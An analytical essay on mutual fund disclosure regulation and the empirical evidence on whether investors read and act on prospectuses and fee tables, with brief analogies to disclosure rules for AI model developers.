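Under the borrowing rule, a fund with $100 million of investors' money can borrow at most $50 million, which gives it $150 million in assets. If those assets lose 20% of their value, the fund has $120 million and still owes $50 million, so its shareholders have $70 million left, a loss of 30%. Its assets are now only 2.4 times its debt, and it has to sell $15 million of securities to pay down the loan by that amount and get back to the required three times. The rule limits how much borrowing can magnify losses, but does not prevent it from doing so.

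*The Investment Company Act of 1940* (Jaretzki, 1941) explains that funds sold shares at a price based on the previous day's close, and that salesmen urged customers to buy when the market was rising. Suppose a fund has 1,000 shares worth $10 each, and its securities rise by 10% during the day. A customer then buys another 1,000 shares at yesterday's price of $10. The fund now has $21,000 and 2,000 shares, each worth $10.50. The customer has gained $500 without taking any risk, at the existing shareholders' expense. Funds now prevent this by filling orders at the next price they calculate.

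Congress also protected investors' ability to leave. A fund may not suspend redemptions for more than seven days, except in an emergency or for a period the SEC allows. Congress limited the sales load to 9% for plans that sold fund shares in monthly installments, after finding that the most widely sold plans charged 17% to 20%. Salesmen had often played down these charges or failed to mention them.

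The committee said the 1933 Act had not stopped the abuses because publicity alone was not enough and because many companies had never had to register. The second reason weakens the evidence for the first. Many investment companies had sold their shares in the 1920s, before federal law required a prospectus, and the committee did not compare the conduct of registered and unregistered companies. So although the record is strong evidence of what managers did without supervision, it is weaker evidence of what they would have done under full disclosure.

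### The case for stopping at disclosure

Many trust officers thought publicity was all the industry needed. Healy quoted a 1936 *New York Times* editorial that summed up their view as "bright sunlight", after which investors should choose for themselves. The editorial disagreed, but some evidence supported the officers.

Investors had already reacted to the scandals. After 1929, shares in companies that did not offer redemption sold for less than the companies' assets were worth, and buyers turned to funds that redeemed shares on demand. In 1931 the New York Stock Exchange said it would consider the independence of a company's directors when deciding whether to list its shares. Jaretzki, a lawyer who represented investment companies and helped draft the Act, reports that many managers had stopped trading with their own companies before the law required it. Tax law also encouraged better practice.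 According to InvestmentNews' *Myths about the Investment Company Act on its 75th anniversary*, a 1936 act exempted mutual funds from tax if they diversified and met other tests.

Jaretzki also considered the SEC's reports one-sided, because no one had tested many of their claims in open argument. That complaint is only partly fair, since companies could bring lawyers to the public hearings, cross-examine witnesses and call their own. Jaretzki did not want to rely on disclosure, and he thought the Act protected investors and gave honest managers clear standards. Most of the industry endorsed the final bill, although it had opposed a stricter version and may have wanted to avoid something worse later.

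Market discipline and fraud law seem least adequate against theft. A fund's assets are mostly cash and securities, which a dishonest manager can move quickly, and indicting the manager doesn't recover them. The right to redeem helps only if the assets are still there and the shares are priced honestly. The managers who voluntarily gave up self-dealing were probably not the ones investors most needed to fear. Disclosure is more likely to be enough where investors can understand and avoid a risk, such as a high fee or a concentrated portfolio. Later research on the 1933 Act and share returns is a more direct test of disclosure than the 1940 hearings.

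An AI disclosure law that copied only Form N-1A would leave out much of what makes a fund's figures believable. Investors can trust a fund's net asset value partly because a custodian holds the securities, an auditor checks the accounts and examiners can see the records. A developer's reported failure rate would need similar support, such as test records that an outsider can inspect.

The damages problem could also arise with AI disclosures. If a developer understates how often its model fails, the subscription price may not change when the real rate is revealed, so a customer who had to prove a fall in price would recover nothing. A law could avoid this by providing for refunds or fixed penalties, or by letting an agency act before anyone has proved a loss. A later section covers the penalties in existing AI laws.

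Even accurate disclosure mainly helps buyers. In the pricing example, a prospectus could have accurately described the use of yesterday's price, and new customers would have had good reason to exploit it at existing shareholders' expense. AI models can also harm people outside the sale, such as a patient whose hospital uses an unreliable model or the victim of a fraud that a model helped commit. Protecting them may require limits on what developers and customers do, even when buyers are well informed.

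## Checking whether investors read it and choose differently

An accurate prospectus helps investors choose a fund only if they, or someone advising them, use it. To find out whether they do, researchers have asked investors what they read and counted visits to the SEC's filing database. They have also run experiments in which people picked funds after seeing different documents, and studied what happened when millions of employees were shown fees under a new rule.

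### What investors say they read

In February 2006 ICI hired a research firm to conduct in-home interviews with 737 people who had bought a stock, bond or mixed fund outside a workplace retirement plan in the previous five years. *Understanding Investor Preferences for Mutual Fund Information* (West and Leonard-Chambers, 2006) reports that two thirds had not consulted the prospectus before their latest purchase. Among those who remembered seeing prospectuses, 52% generally read very little or none of them, and only 8% read all of them.

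Even so, 74% of the buyers said they had looked at or asked about a fund's fees. Only 34% had consulted the prospectus, so at least 40% did so without it. Many probably relied on other people or websites: 73% got information from a professional adviser, 46% from websites, and 40% from friends, family or colleagues. An adviser can pass on an expense ratio accurately, but may also earn a commission on the sale. Someone who asks about a fee hasn't necessarily compared it with another fund's.

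Ten years earlier, ICI had already found that half of recent buyers did not consult a prospectus at all before buying. ICI's members stood to gain from such results because shorter documents cost less to print and mail. But the Consumer Federation of America (2006), a consumer group, also found that most investors did not consider the prospectus very valuable when choosing a fund. Many investors in its survey also appeared to give relatively little weight to fees, a less favorable finding than ICI's.

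Investors have since described their own habits more favorably. In 2020, nearly nine in ten fund-owning households said they reviewed fees, and 40% called fees very important, according to ICI's *Investors Carefully Consider Fees and Expenses When Selecting Mutual Funds* (2021). Wealth Professional, a trade publication, reported in *What really matters to mutual fund investors?* that the figures in the 2025 survey were more than nine in ten and nearly half. In the same survey, 95% said they reviewed how risky a fund's investments were (ICI, 2026).

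Part of the rise since 2006 may come from a change in the questions. The 2006 interviewers asked about one recent purchase, while the 2025 survey asked what households typically review, and people may describe their habits more favorably than their last decision.

ICI came closer to a real test with *Mutual Fund Investors’ Views on Shareholder Reports* (Holden, Seligman and Schrass, 2018), an online survey of 1,233 fund investors about the long reports that funds then sent to shareholders. Of those who remembered receiving the reports, 63% read very little or none of them, and 29% threw them away unread. After seeing a two-page summary, 92% of all respondents said they would be more likely to read a document like that.

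They also asked the investors to find facts in the two-page summary, which people could keep open in a separate window for as long as they liked. About three quarters correctly named the fund's largest holding, but only 54% picked out the cheapest share class, the one with the lowest expense ratio. That 54% is a better guide to how the summary would work in practice than the finding that 92% liked it.

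### What the SEC's visitor logs record

The SEC has published logs of requests to EDGAR, so researchers can count visits instead of relying on people's memories. *Retail Investor Attention and Mutual Fund Performance* (Ding, 2025) uses the logs from 2006 to mid-2017 to count how often people opened funds' annual and semiannual shareholder reports. Because much of EDGAR's traffic comes from software, Ding excluded any IP address that downloaded more than 1,000 files in a day or more than five in a minute, fetched the text files that programs usually read, or gave no details of its browser.

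The average report, at about 43,000 words, got 186 human views in three months. Ding compares this with an earlier study's average of 7,834 views for ordinary companies' annual reports. The two studies counted views somewhat differently, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. A single filing can also cover several funds, so the number of views per fund is even lower. But funds also sent these reports directly to shareholders and posted them on their own websites, and the SEC's logs don't record that reading.

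*Essays on Mutual Fund Investor Attention*, a doctoral dissertation (Wymbs, 2021), examined views of every type of fund filing in the same logs. Prospectus filings were the most viewed. When a fund group's share of all views rose well above its recent level, slightly more money came in the following month. A typical spike was associated with extra net flows of 2.3 basis points, or $230,000 for a group with $1 billion in assets. For actively managed stock funds, the link came from views of filings more than 30 days old, which suggests that investors keep using disclosures after the first month.

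In both studies, attention was linked mainly to buying. Wymbs found that spikes in views predicted new investments but not withdrawals. Ding found that attention was linked to extra money going into funds that had done well, but not to extra money leaving funds that had done badly. Neither result proves that reading caused anyone to invest, since someone who has almost decided to buy may look up the fund just to confirm the choice.

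The link in Wymbs's data also disappeared once Morningstar, a research company that grades funds with stars, began rating a group's unrated funds. Investors may turn to official filings mainly when nobody has summarized the information for them.

### Four nearly identical funds

We cannot learn from surveys and logs whether people would choose better funds if they read more. In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010) gave prospectuses to 730 people and tied their pay to the funds they chose. The subjects were 391 Harvard staff, 252 students at the Wharton business school, nearly all MBA students, and 87 others, mostly college students. Each divided a hypothetical $10,000 among four real funds.

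All four funds tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so they earned nearly identical returns before fees. The researchers handled the investments and nobody received any services, so an expensive fund could not make up for its fees with better service or advice. The best choice was therefore to put all the money into the cheapest fund. One randomly chosen student would win any gain that his or her portfolio made over the following year. Every staff member would receive a month's gain, so the best portfolio was worth about $94 more to each of them than the worst.

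The funds charged loads of 2.5% to 5.75%, on top of their running costs. Barber, Odean and Zheng had found in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (2005) that investors react more to loads than to expense ratios, which makes sense because loads are easier to notice. Choi and colleagues therefore expected their subjects to notice these fees more readily than the fees of index funds in general, many of which have no load.

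The researchers also chose funds whose prospectuses tended to show higher long-term returns when the fees were higher, so students who chased past returns would tend to pay more. The Mason Street fund, for example, would cost a student $555 for the year, against $309 for the Allegiant fund, but its prospectus showed a return of 5.90% a year since launch, against Allegiant's 1.28%. Most of that difference arose because Mason Street had started earlier, when the index stood at 757 instead of 1,047, which had no bearing on which fund would do better in the future.

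Some subjects received only the four prospectuses. Others also got a page listing each fund's load, expense ratio and total cost in dollars. A third set got a page of long-term past returns, and some of the staff got a page explaining what an S&P 500 index fund is. The table shows the average fees on $10,000 for the first two sets. The staff's minimum is lower because they invested for only a month and had a slightly different menu of funds.

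| Group | Lowest possible fees | With prospectuses only | With the fee sheet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harvard staff | $255 | $456 | $432 |
| MBA students | $309 | $421 | $366 |
| College students | $309 | $431 | $410 |

With prospectuses alone, the staff overpaid by $201, or 201 basis points. MBA students overpaid by 112 basis points and college students by 122. The staff would have paid less, $431, if they had split the money equally among the four funds.

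They reported reading the documents for about 14 minutes on average, but they ranked the past year's performance as the most important factor in their choice and fees only fifth. MBA students ranked fees first, yet they paid only about $10 less in fees than college students, who ranked them eighth. Either the MBA students had trouble finding the fees in four long documents, or they still chose funds partly for their past returns.

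The fee sheet removed the work of finding the fees but helped only modestly. It closed about half of the MBA students' gap, 17% of the college students' and 12% of the staff's, though the college group was too small to rule out chance. Even with the sheet, 81% of MBA students and about 90% of the others did not put all their money into the cheapest fund.

Those percentages make the mistake look slightly worse than it was. For students, the second-cheapest fund cost only $11 more than the cheapest, so someone who split the money between the two lost very little but still counts as a failure. The share of money put into the two expensive funds is more revealing: even with the fee sheet, it was 49% for staff, 37% for college students and 20% for MBA students.

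College students who got the page of past returns paid $55 more in fees than those who got only prospectuses, because they put more of their money in Mason Street. The same page had no clear effect on staff, who had probably found the returns on their own. The explanation of index funds lowered staff fees by $15, a difference small enough to be due to chance. No one received both the explanation and the fee sheet, so the experiment didn't test how people choose when they know both that the funds are nearly identical and what each one costs.

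These subjects were better educated and knew more about investing than most Americans, so ordinary buyers might well do worse. The subjects who paid the most had some idea they were making a mistake. They were less confident in their choices and thought professional advice would be more likely to change those choices.

### A shorter prospectus, the same choices

The SEC proposed the summary prospectus in December 2007. The same three researchers, with John Beshears, heard about it in January, ran an experiment in February and sent the SEC preliminary results by the end of that month. They analyzed the choices of 186 Harvard staff in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals’ Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011). Each participant chose how to invest a hypothetical $100,000 among four stock funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. Their earnings depended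 on how one of the two portfolios performed and were expected to be about $100.

The researchers randomly gave 62 people the full statutory prospectuses and 62 people summaries in the SEC's proposed format. The remaining 62 got the summaries and could ask for the full versions. Very few did, so the researchers analyzed everyone who received a summary as one group.

The summaries made no detectable difference to what people chose. Among those investing for a year, total fees on the stock portfolio averaged 4.18% with summaries and 3.86% with full prospectuses. On the bond portfolio, they averaged 3.37% with summaries and 3.54% with full prospectuses. Chance could explain both differences, and the past returns of the chosen funds were similar. People who read the summaries were no more confident in their decisions. The experiment found no sign of a large improvement, though given its size it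 could have missed a small one.

People who received the summaries spent an average of 22.5 minutes on the two portfolios, compared with 31.2 minutes for people with full prospectuses. Saving almost nine minutes without choosing any worse is a benefit. But the SEC had hoped that the summary would lead to better-informed decisions and more competitive markets, and the experiment found no support for that.

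The experiment also tested whether people understand loads. Half the subjects were investing for a year and half for only a month. Loads matter much more to someone who will sell after a month. Suppose one fund has a 2% load and another has none. The first fund invests only 98 cents of each dollar, so to catch up within a month it must outperform the other by about 2%, which compounds to about 27% over a year.

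People with a one-month horizon chose funds with loads and redemption fees averaging 3.00%, two percentage points more than the lowest available, and the summary didn't help them. No sensible investor would expect the more expensive funds to outperform by that much in a month. So although Barber, Odean and Zheng found that investors react more to loads than to running costs, that doesn't mean investors understand loads well enough to avoid them when they should.

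The study's researchers recruited 314 people but discarded 125 after finding errors in the summaries they had written for two of the funds. They left out everyone whose menu included those funds, even people who had received only the full prospectuses, so the cut should not favor either format. They dropped three more people to keep the groups equal. The results were much the same with the discarded subjects included, but losing 40% of the sample made small effects harder to detect.

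A more important limitation for the SEC's purposes is that everyone in the experiment had the documents and was paid for their time. Most real buyers never open the full prospectus, so a summary might help by persuading more of them to read something. In a 2008 ICI survey, more than 500 fund investors saw a mock-up of the summary and said they were more likely to use it than the long version. The Harvard experiment could not test whether investors would use it. Those who did would still have to work out what a load costs them, which the Harvard staff failed to do with either document.

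### A table of every option

In 2012 the U.S. Labor Department began requiring a different kind of disclosure for 401(k) plans, retirement accounts in which employees choose investments from a menu that their employer has set up. Those who run a plan must send every participant a summary of the fees and past returns of all the options on the menu. In the department's sample table, an S&P 500 index fund that charges 0.18% a year, or $1.80 per $1,000, appears directly above a large-company fund that charges 2.45%, or $24.50.

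Prospectuses and other public filings already contained this information. The rule changed only where participants saw it and how easily they could compare funds.

Kronlund, Pool and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Sight No More?*, studied how participants responded. They collected the menus of nearly 1,400 plans a year from 2010 to 2013, and a typical menu had about 21 options. By 2013, these plans had about 18 million participants and held $1.3 trillion, roughly a third of all the money in 401(k) plans.

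The researchers measured each fund's plan share, meaning its percentage of the money in the plan's mutual funds. They then worked out how that share changed each year, leaving out changes that came from the funds' returns. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

Change in plan share = a × fee + b × after + c × (fee × after) + other factors

"After" is 1 for the two years following the rule and 0 for the two years before it. The number c measures how much more strongly participants responded to fees once they had the table. The other factors let the researchers compare the same fund in the same plan before and after the rule. They also account for events that affected one type of fund or one fund company, such as a year when bond funds were popular.

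The estimate of c was −0.474, so a fund whose expense ratio was 0.36 percentage points higher lost an extra 0.17 points of plan share a year (0.474 × 0.36).

Suppose a plan has $100 million, all in mutual funds, and one fund charges 0.36 points more than otherwise similar funds on the menu. After the rule, that fund would lose about 0.17 points of the plan's money, or $170,000, more each year than if participants had still given fees as little attention as before. If the fund began with 2.9% of the plan's money, the median in the study, it would have $2.9 million, and the additional loss would be about 6% of that.

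The savings are much smaller than the amount that moves. If all $170,000 went to funds charging 0.36 percentage points less, participants would save a combined $612 a year in fees. After two years at that pace, $340,000 would have moved and the savings would be $1,224 a year. This estimate ignores market growth and covers only one expensive fund, while a real menu may have several.

Kronlund and colleagues roughly estimate the total savings at $490 million a year in the plans they studied, or about $27 per participant. The estimate comes from comparing the cheaper and more expensive halves of each menu, without the controls used in the main analysis. It also applies the saving to all the money in the plans, including employer stock and other investments outside the main analysis, so it may well be too high.

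The rule applied to every plan at the same time, so the researchers had no randomly chosen group without the table. Instead, they repeated the analysis for nine earlier four-year periods and found no comparable shift and no sign that participants had been growing steadily more sensitive to fees. They also found that investors in mutual funds outside the sampled plans did not become more sensitive to fees after 2012.

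The result was similar when the researchers left out plans that had dropped an option that year, which suggests that the shift to cheaper funds wasn't due only to employers changing their menus. A fund charging 0.36 percentage points more also became eight percentage points more likely to have more money leaving than coming in. Regular contributions keep going into a fund until participants change their instructions, so this is good evidence that some participants deliberately moved money out.

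The response was stronger in plans where participants contributed more on average, and weaker in plans with more than 24 options. The researchers found no clear change for target-date funds, which shift toward safer investments as a chosen retirement year approaches. Employers often make these funds the default, and someone who picks one is probably choosing by retirement date rather than fees.

### Last year's winners and employer stock

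The Labor Department's rule also requires returns over one, five and ten years, and the one-year figure usually comes first. After the rule, a fund whose one-year return was 15 percentage points higher attracted extra money equal to 0.31% of the plan's mutual fund assets a year, or $310,000 in the $100 million plan. By the same measure, a 0.36-point difference in fees had an effect of 0.20%, or $200,000. Participants did not respond clearly to five- and ten-year returns.

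So the disclosure that drew people to cheap funds also seems to have drawn them to funds with high recent returns. Lower fees reliably save investors money, but high returns may not continue.

Some of this effect may not be real, because participants may have favored funds with high recent returns just as much before the rule. Before 2012, those who looked up a fund's one-year return did so at different times and saw different figures. Afterwards, all participants received the same figure at about the same time, which makes any response easier to detect.

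The other side effect was that participants in plans with expensive mutual funds moved more money into their employer's stock after the rule. About two thirds of the plans offered this stock, usually without a fee. Where the average fund fee was 0.19 percentage points higher, the extra shift was about 0.25% of the plan's assets, or $250,000 in a $100 million plan that offers employer stock.

That is a small amount, but the shift could do more harm than the fees it avoids. A mutual fund spreads its money over many companies, while employees who own their employer's stock can lose their savings and their jobs at the same time. Employer stock looks like the best deal when only fees are compared.

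### Why the results differ

The summary prospectus shortened the description of each fund, but to compare four funds, the Harvard staff still had to find the same line in four documents and keep track of the numbers. The Labor Department's table put the numbers for different funds side by side. After the 2012 rule, the cheapest fund on a menu attracted more money than its low fee alone would predict, as if some participants had looked down the column for the smallest number.

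But the fee sheet in the S&P 500 experiment was also a side-by-side table, and most people who received it still overpaid. The two results are closer than they appear because the studies measured different things. Choi and colleagues measured how near people came to the best possible choice, while Kronlund and colleagues measured whether money moved in the right direction, which can happen even if most people do nothing. The average account in their plans held $77,200, so a $100 million plan would have about 1,300 participants, and the $170,000 would equal only two or three average accounts. In both studies, a table of fees moved some money toward cheaper funds and left most of it where it was.

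The settings differed too. Employees were investing their own retirement savings and had up to two years to act, while the experimental subjects had a small payment at stake and usually finished within half an hour. This may explain why some employees withdrew money from expensive funds, but it can't explain why the log studies, which also covered real investors, found extra buying but no extra selling. Perhaps people who look up a fund on EDGAR are already interested in buying it, while the pension table also reached people who owned an expensive fund and had never thought to check.

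Comparisons can also draw people's attention to the wrong things. Beshears and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Kozup, Howlett and Pagano in which very brief summaries comparing a fund with similar ones made people more responsive to past performance. This is weaker evidence than the other studies because the funds were fictional and the subjects only rated their intentions. But the page of past returns had the same effect on students in the S&P 500 experiment, and the pension table may have affected employees the same way.

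For frontier models, this evidence favors publishing a common table of results over shortening system cards. The leading AI models would fit on one page, whereas the thousands of mutual funds on sale are too many to compare usefully in a table. The table would be difficult to fill in because results depend on the test setup, so developers would have to run the same tests under the same conditions to make their results comparable.

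The first column would need particular care, because buyers might treat a headline score the way employees seem to have treated one-year returns. Low numbers could also mislead buyers, as the missing fee on employer stock misled employees. A developer that had barely tested its model might report the fewest failures, which would make the model look the safest on the page.

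## Reaching investors through employers, raters and markets

Most investors don't read prospectuses, but they may still benefit if someone else does. A rating firm can turn thousands of filings into simple grades, and an employer can choose better funds for its staff. Professional traders can push the price of a security toward the value they estimate from the filings. Researchers have found some support for each route, but trading helps mutual fund buyers far less than buyers of company shares.

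### Ratings

On March 1, 2016, Morningstar began grading more than 20,000 mutual funds on sustainability. Another firm, Sustainalytics, uses public documents to score companies on their environmental, social and governance records. Morningstar averages the scores of the companies each fund owns, giving more weight to larger holdings, and ranks the fund against others in its category. The top 10% get five globes and the bottom 10% get one. All the information behind the grades was available before, but few investors could have combined it without a lot of work.

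Hartzmark and Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, compared fund flows in the nine months before the ratings appeared and the eleven months after. Before the ratings, funds that would later get one globe had similar flows to those that would get five. Afterwards, five-globe funds gained about 4% of their assets compared with the average fund, and one-globe funds lost about 6%. They estimate that the ratings brought $24 billion to $32 billion into five-globe funds and drove $12 billion to $15 billion out of one-globe funds.

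Other differences between the funds do not seem to explain this. Among funds with similar past returns, size, age and fees, a $1 billion fund with one globe received about $4 million less a month than one with two, three or four globes, and one with five globes received about $3.3 million more.

Investors responded only to the highest and lowest grades. Funds with two, three and four globes had much the same flows. Morningstar also printed each fund's exact score and percentile rank in smaller type beside the globes, but neither had a measurable effect. A fund just above the bottom tenth could therefore keep money that an almost identical fund just below the cutoff lost.

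It is less clear whether the ratings helped people choose well. Hartzmark and Sussman found no sign that five-globe funds earned higher returns over eleven months, though that is a short test. In a separate experiment, MBA students and online participants expected funds with more globes to earn more and carry less risk. Some investors may have wanted to own more sustainable companies, and the rating could be useful to them whatever the returns. But people who used the globes to forecast performance were relying on a rating that did not measure it.

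Morningstar is better known for its stars, which grade funds on their past risk-adjusted returns. Investors moved money in response to the globes even among funds with the same number of stars. Wymbs's study of the SEC's visitor logs suggested that some investors may use the stars in place of official filings. Neither finding shows how much money investors move because of the stars, or whether those who follow them do better.

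### Employers

Because employers choose the funds on a 401(k) menu, one careful reader at the employer can help hundreds of employees who don't read the prospectuses. But many employers leave much of this work to a service provider that keeps the plan's records and recommends funds.

To earn money, the provider can charge the plan directly or take a share of the fees that the funds on the menu charge investors, which is called revenue sharing. The shared money often comes from a fund's 12b-1 fee, a yearly charge for distribution and services that is part of the expense ratio. Revenue sharing can pay for real work, such as tracking each employee's account, but it also gives the provider a reason to recommend expensive funds.

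From 2009, employers with more than 100 people in their plans had to report both kinds of pay to the Labor Department. Surveys still found that many employers did not know whether their providers shared revenue with funds, perhaps because they let the providers fill in the form. In 2012, when the department introduced the fee table for employees, it also made providers send employers an estimate of their total expected earnings from the plan. Employers had to use this estimate to judge whether the pay was reasonable.

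In *I can see clearly now*, Badoer, Costello and James (2020) found that after the rule, providers earned less from revenue sharing and more from direct fees, and smaller plans paid less in total. The 2018 draft covers 39,519 plans from 2010 to 2014. Indirect pay fell by roughly 3 basis points of a plan's assets, or 36% of its earlier average of about 8 basis points. The median plan held about $8 million. At the average rate, its provider would have earned $6,400 a year indirectly before the rule and about $4,100 after it.

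Higher direct fees replaced some of the lost income, and in larger plans total pay did not fall significantly. The researchers think large employers, which are more likely to have benefits specialists, already knew about revenue sharing and had bargained over it. Small employers had more to learn from the new estimates.

The figures are incomplete because employers did not have to list providers that earned less than $5,000, and providers could describe indirect pay with a formula instead of a dollar amount. If more providers switched to formulas after 2012, part of the measured fall would not be real. The rule also applied to every plan at once, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in those years.

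Fund companies' response is stronger evidence because it has a comparison group. After 2012, they introduced many new retirement share classes with low 12b-1 fees, without a similar increase in classes for the general public, which the rule did not cover. In a random sample of 400 plans, Badoer and colleagues also found that small plans were adding funds with lower 12b-1 fees than those already on their menus. The largest plans showed no such change.

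Kronlund and colleagues found no sudden change in menus around 2012, which seems to contradict this. But the plans they studied held more than $900 million on average, compared with $58 million in the provider study, so most of the employers running them were probably already paying attention. Employers also knew the rule was coming, and some may have changed their menus early.

### New shares before and after the 1933 Act

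Traders who read a company's filings can profit by buying its shares when they are underpriced and selling when they are overpriced. Their trades move the price, so someone who hasn't read the filings should still pay roughly what the shares are worth. If the 1933 Act improved this process, people who bought newly issued shares should have fared better after the Act than before it.

Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, tested this with industrial companies' larger share issues from 1923 to 1928 and from 1949 to 1955. He followed each issue's price for five years and divided its growth by the market's. If a new share rose by 20% while the market rose by 50%, its score was 1.20 / 1.50, or 80 on a scale where 100 means the share matched the market. The table gives the average scores for common stock.

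| Years after issue | Issued 1923–28 | Issued 1949–55 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 |

In both periods, buyers fell almost a fifth behind the market in the first year. The later issues did better after the first year, but the difference was statistically significant only in the third and fourth years. Stigler gave most weight to the first year because he thought investors soon learn from a new company's results. He doubted that the SEC had "saved the purchasers of new issues one dollar" after counting the costs of regulation.

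A third of the earlier issues came out in 1928, just before the Great Depression, and did especially badly. Weighting each year of issue equally shrinks the gap after three years from about 16 points to 8. This supports the argument that bad timing explains part of the difference, but it doesn't show that the Act had no effect.

The original figures also contained calculation errors. According to the legal scholar Joel Seligman, the economists Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected the errors and found that the later issues did better in all five years. When Stigler recalculated, they did better in four. Some of these differences were still too small to rule out chance. Seligman adds that the test ignored dividends and did not match shares by how strongly their prices react to the market.

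The spread of outcomes changed more clearly than the average. After one year, the standard deviation of the scores was 43.7 for the earlier issues and 23.9 for the later ones. Friend and Herman thought better information had led to fewer surprises, while Stigler thought the SEC had mainly kept new companies out of the market. In a subset of the data, companies less than three years old made 38 of 53 issues in the 1920s but 6 of 26 in the later period.

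Both explanations could be true, since investors who can see a new company's risks may refuse to buy its shares. Two decades, a depression and a war separate the samples, so the comparison can't show how much of the change the law caused.

### Companies that had to start reporting

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies listed on stock exchanges to keep publishing financial reports after they have sold their shares. In 1973 the economist George Benston studied share prices around the time companies filed their annual reports and found no sign that the filings gave investors useful new information. He also argued that companies had disclosed enough voluntarily before the Act.

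SEC commissioner Sommer (1973) replied in a speech, *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*, that investors usually learn a company's earnings weeks before the annual report reaches the SEC. The share price has already moved by then, but the company may have announced its earnings more honestly because it knew it would have to file them. Before the Act, 38% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange did not disclose their sales, and 54% did not disclose the cost of the goods they sold.

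Commissioner Sommer's point about timing is a serious problem for Benston's test, but it does not show that the filings make earlier announcements more honest. Sommer also admitted that many of the SEC's judgments about what investors need did not come from empirical research.

Another reason returns can be a poor guide to the value of disclosure is that share prices adjust. Suppose a company earns $10 a share each year, its managers waste $1 of that, and investors want a 10% return. They will pay $90 for the $9 a year that reaches them. If a disclosure law embarrasses the managers into stopping, investors receive $10 a year and the price rises to $100. Existing shareholders gain about 11%. Anyone who buys the next day pays $100 and earns 10% a year, the same return as a buyer before the law.

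A study of returns after purchase could therefore miss the benefit if earlier buyers had expected the waste and paid less. To find the benefit, researchers need to look for a jump in price when companies first become subject to the law.

In 1964, Congress extended disclosure requirements to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange. This created a good opportunity to study the requirements' effects. The companies had to register with the SEC, publish regular financial reports, give shareholders detailed information before votes, and report insiders' holdings and trades. Some were already registered and publishing reports because they had sold shares to the public since 1936. Companies on the main exchanges already met all four requirements.

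In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005) compared the prices of 1,196 over-the-counter securities with those of similar companies on the New York and American stock exchanges. Between January 1963, before Congress passed the law, and November 1965, when most companies had to comply, shares in companies new to all four duties gained 11.5% to 22.1% more than those of similar listed companies. Over the following year, when investors learned little more about the law, they found no significant difference in returns.

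The size of the gain depends on how the researchers adjusted for market movements and for differences between companies. Without adjustment, the gain was too small to rule out chance. A second test avoids this problem because companies registered on different dates, and a general rise in over-the-counter shares would not coincide with each company's date. In the ten weeks around the news that a company had complied, its shares gained about 3.5% more than expected, which is a smaller but more convincing effect.

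By the higher estimates, the law added $3.2 billion to $6.2 billion, in 2005 dollars, to the value of the companies new to all four duties. Some of this may be a transfer from managers to shareholders rather than a gain to the economy. Greenstone and colleagues suggest that disclosure made managers pay more attention to shareholders' interests, and sales and profits did grow faster at these companies than at listed ones.

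The legal scholar Edmund Kitch offered another explanation in a comment published with a shorter version of the study by Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006). He argued that published accounts make a company cheaper to analyze, so buyers can pay more for its shares. Companies that already published accounts and only had to add the information for shareholder votes and the insider reports showed no clear gain over the whole period, which fits Kitch's view that the accounts mattered most. But these companies' shares also rose by about 3.5% when they complied, so investors may have valued the checks on insiders too.

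### Why fund prices don't protect buyers

A mutual fund sells and redeems its shares at net asset value, so their price doesn't fall when investors learn that the fund's fees are too high.

If two funds hold identical stocks worth $100 a share and have no sales load, both sell for $100, even if one has an expense ratio of 0.05% and the other 1%. An investor who plans to hold for ten years and then redeem at net asset value should pay only about $91 for a share of the expensive fund, because its higher fees will consume the difference. But no matter how many experts read the prospectus and avoid the expensive fund, its price doesn't fall, so a buyer who hasn't read the prospectus gets no discount.

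Investors in companies that don't redeem their shares have to sell to each other instead. When these shares sold at a discount to the value of the companies' holdings after 1929, new buyers at least paid less for a company that others distrusted.

When investors lose confidence in a mutual fund, they take money out and the fund shrinks, which is why Hartzmark and Sussman could measure the effect of the globes so directly. Withdrawals put some pressure on the sponsor. If a $1 billion fund with an expense ratio of 1% loses 5% of its assets, its yearly fee income falls by $500,000. The sponsor might cut fees to win investors back, but until it does, those who stay pay the same percentage as before, or possibly a higher one, because the fund has to spread its fixed costs over fewer assets.

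Fund investors benefit from the disclosures of the companies their fund owns, because the fund trades those companies' shares at market prices that reflect the disclosures. The fund's own prospectus does not protect them in this way.

### When an intermediary helps

To help people who don't read disclosures, an intermediary needs comparable data, a reason to care about the result, and the power to act on it. Morningstar could rank thousands of funds because the funds all publish their holdings and Sustainalytics scores companies on a common scale. An employer has a harder time comparing two providers if one gives a dollar amount and the other a formula. Evaluators of AI models have the same problem when developers use different test setups.

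Traders care because they can profit. Employers don't usually pay the fund fees, but the law requires them to act in their employees' interests, and employees can sue if they don't. Service providers had data and influence before 2012, but revenue sharing could reward them for recommending a worse fund. Rating firms are harder to judge, because a rating can attract plenty of attention before anyone knows whether it helps investors. Soon after Morningstar introduced its globe ratings, people searched for them on Google about as often as for its star ratings.

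Employers have the most direct power over funds, because they can remove an expensive one from the menu or demand a cheaper share class. Employees then pay less without reading anything. A rating firm can only persuade investors to move their money. Traders can correct the price of a company's shares, but they can only avoid a mutual fund that they discover is a bad deal.

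## Guarding against firms that comply and confuse

Rating firms and employers depend on the information funds provide, and a fund can answer every item on Form N-1A and still be hard to compare with its rivals. It can hide its fees in long sentences, take a fashionable name or replace a benchmark it has failed to beat. Much of this is legal. Researchers can often detect these practices in public filings, but they can rarely prove that managers meant to mislead.

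### Complex wording and complex fees

A prospectus may be long simply because the fund is complicated. *Obfuscation in Mutual Funds* (deHaan, Song and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by studying funds that track the S&P 500. These funds own the same shares, carry the same risks and follow the same regulations, so there is little reason for their prospectuses to differ. Before fees, the returns of the 38 funds in the sample differed from the index by an average of only 3.5 basis points. Their fees varied much more, with a standard deviation of 51 basis points within a year.

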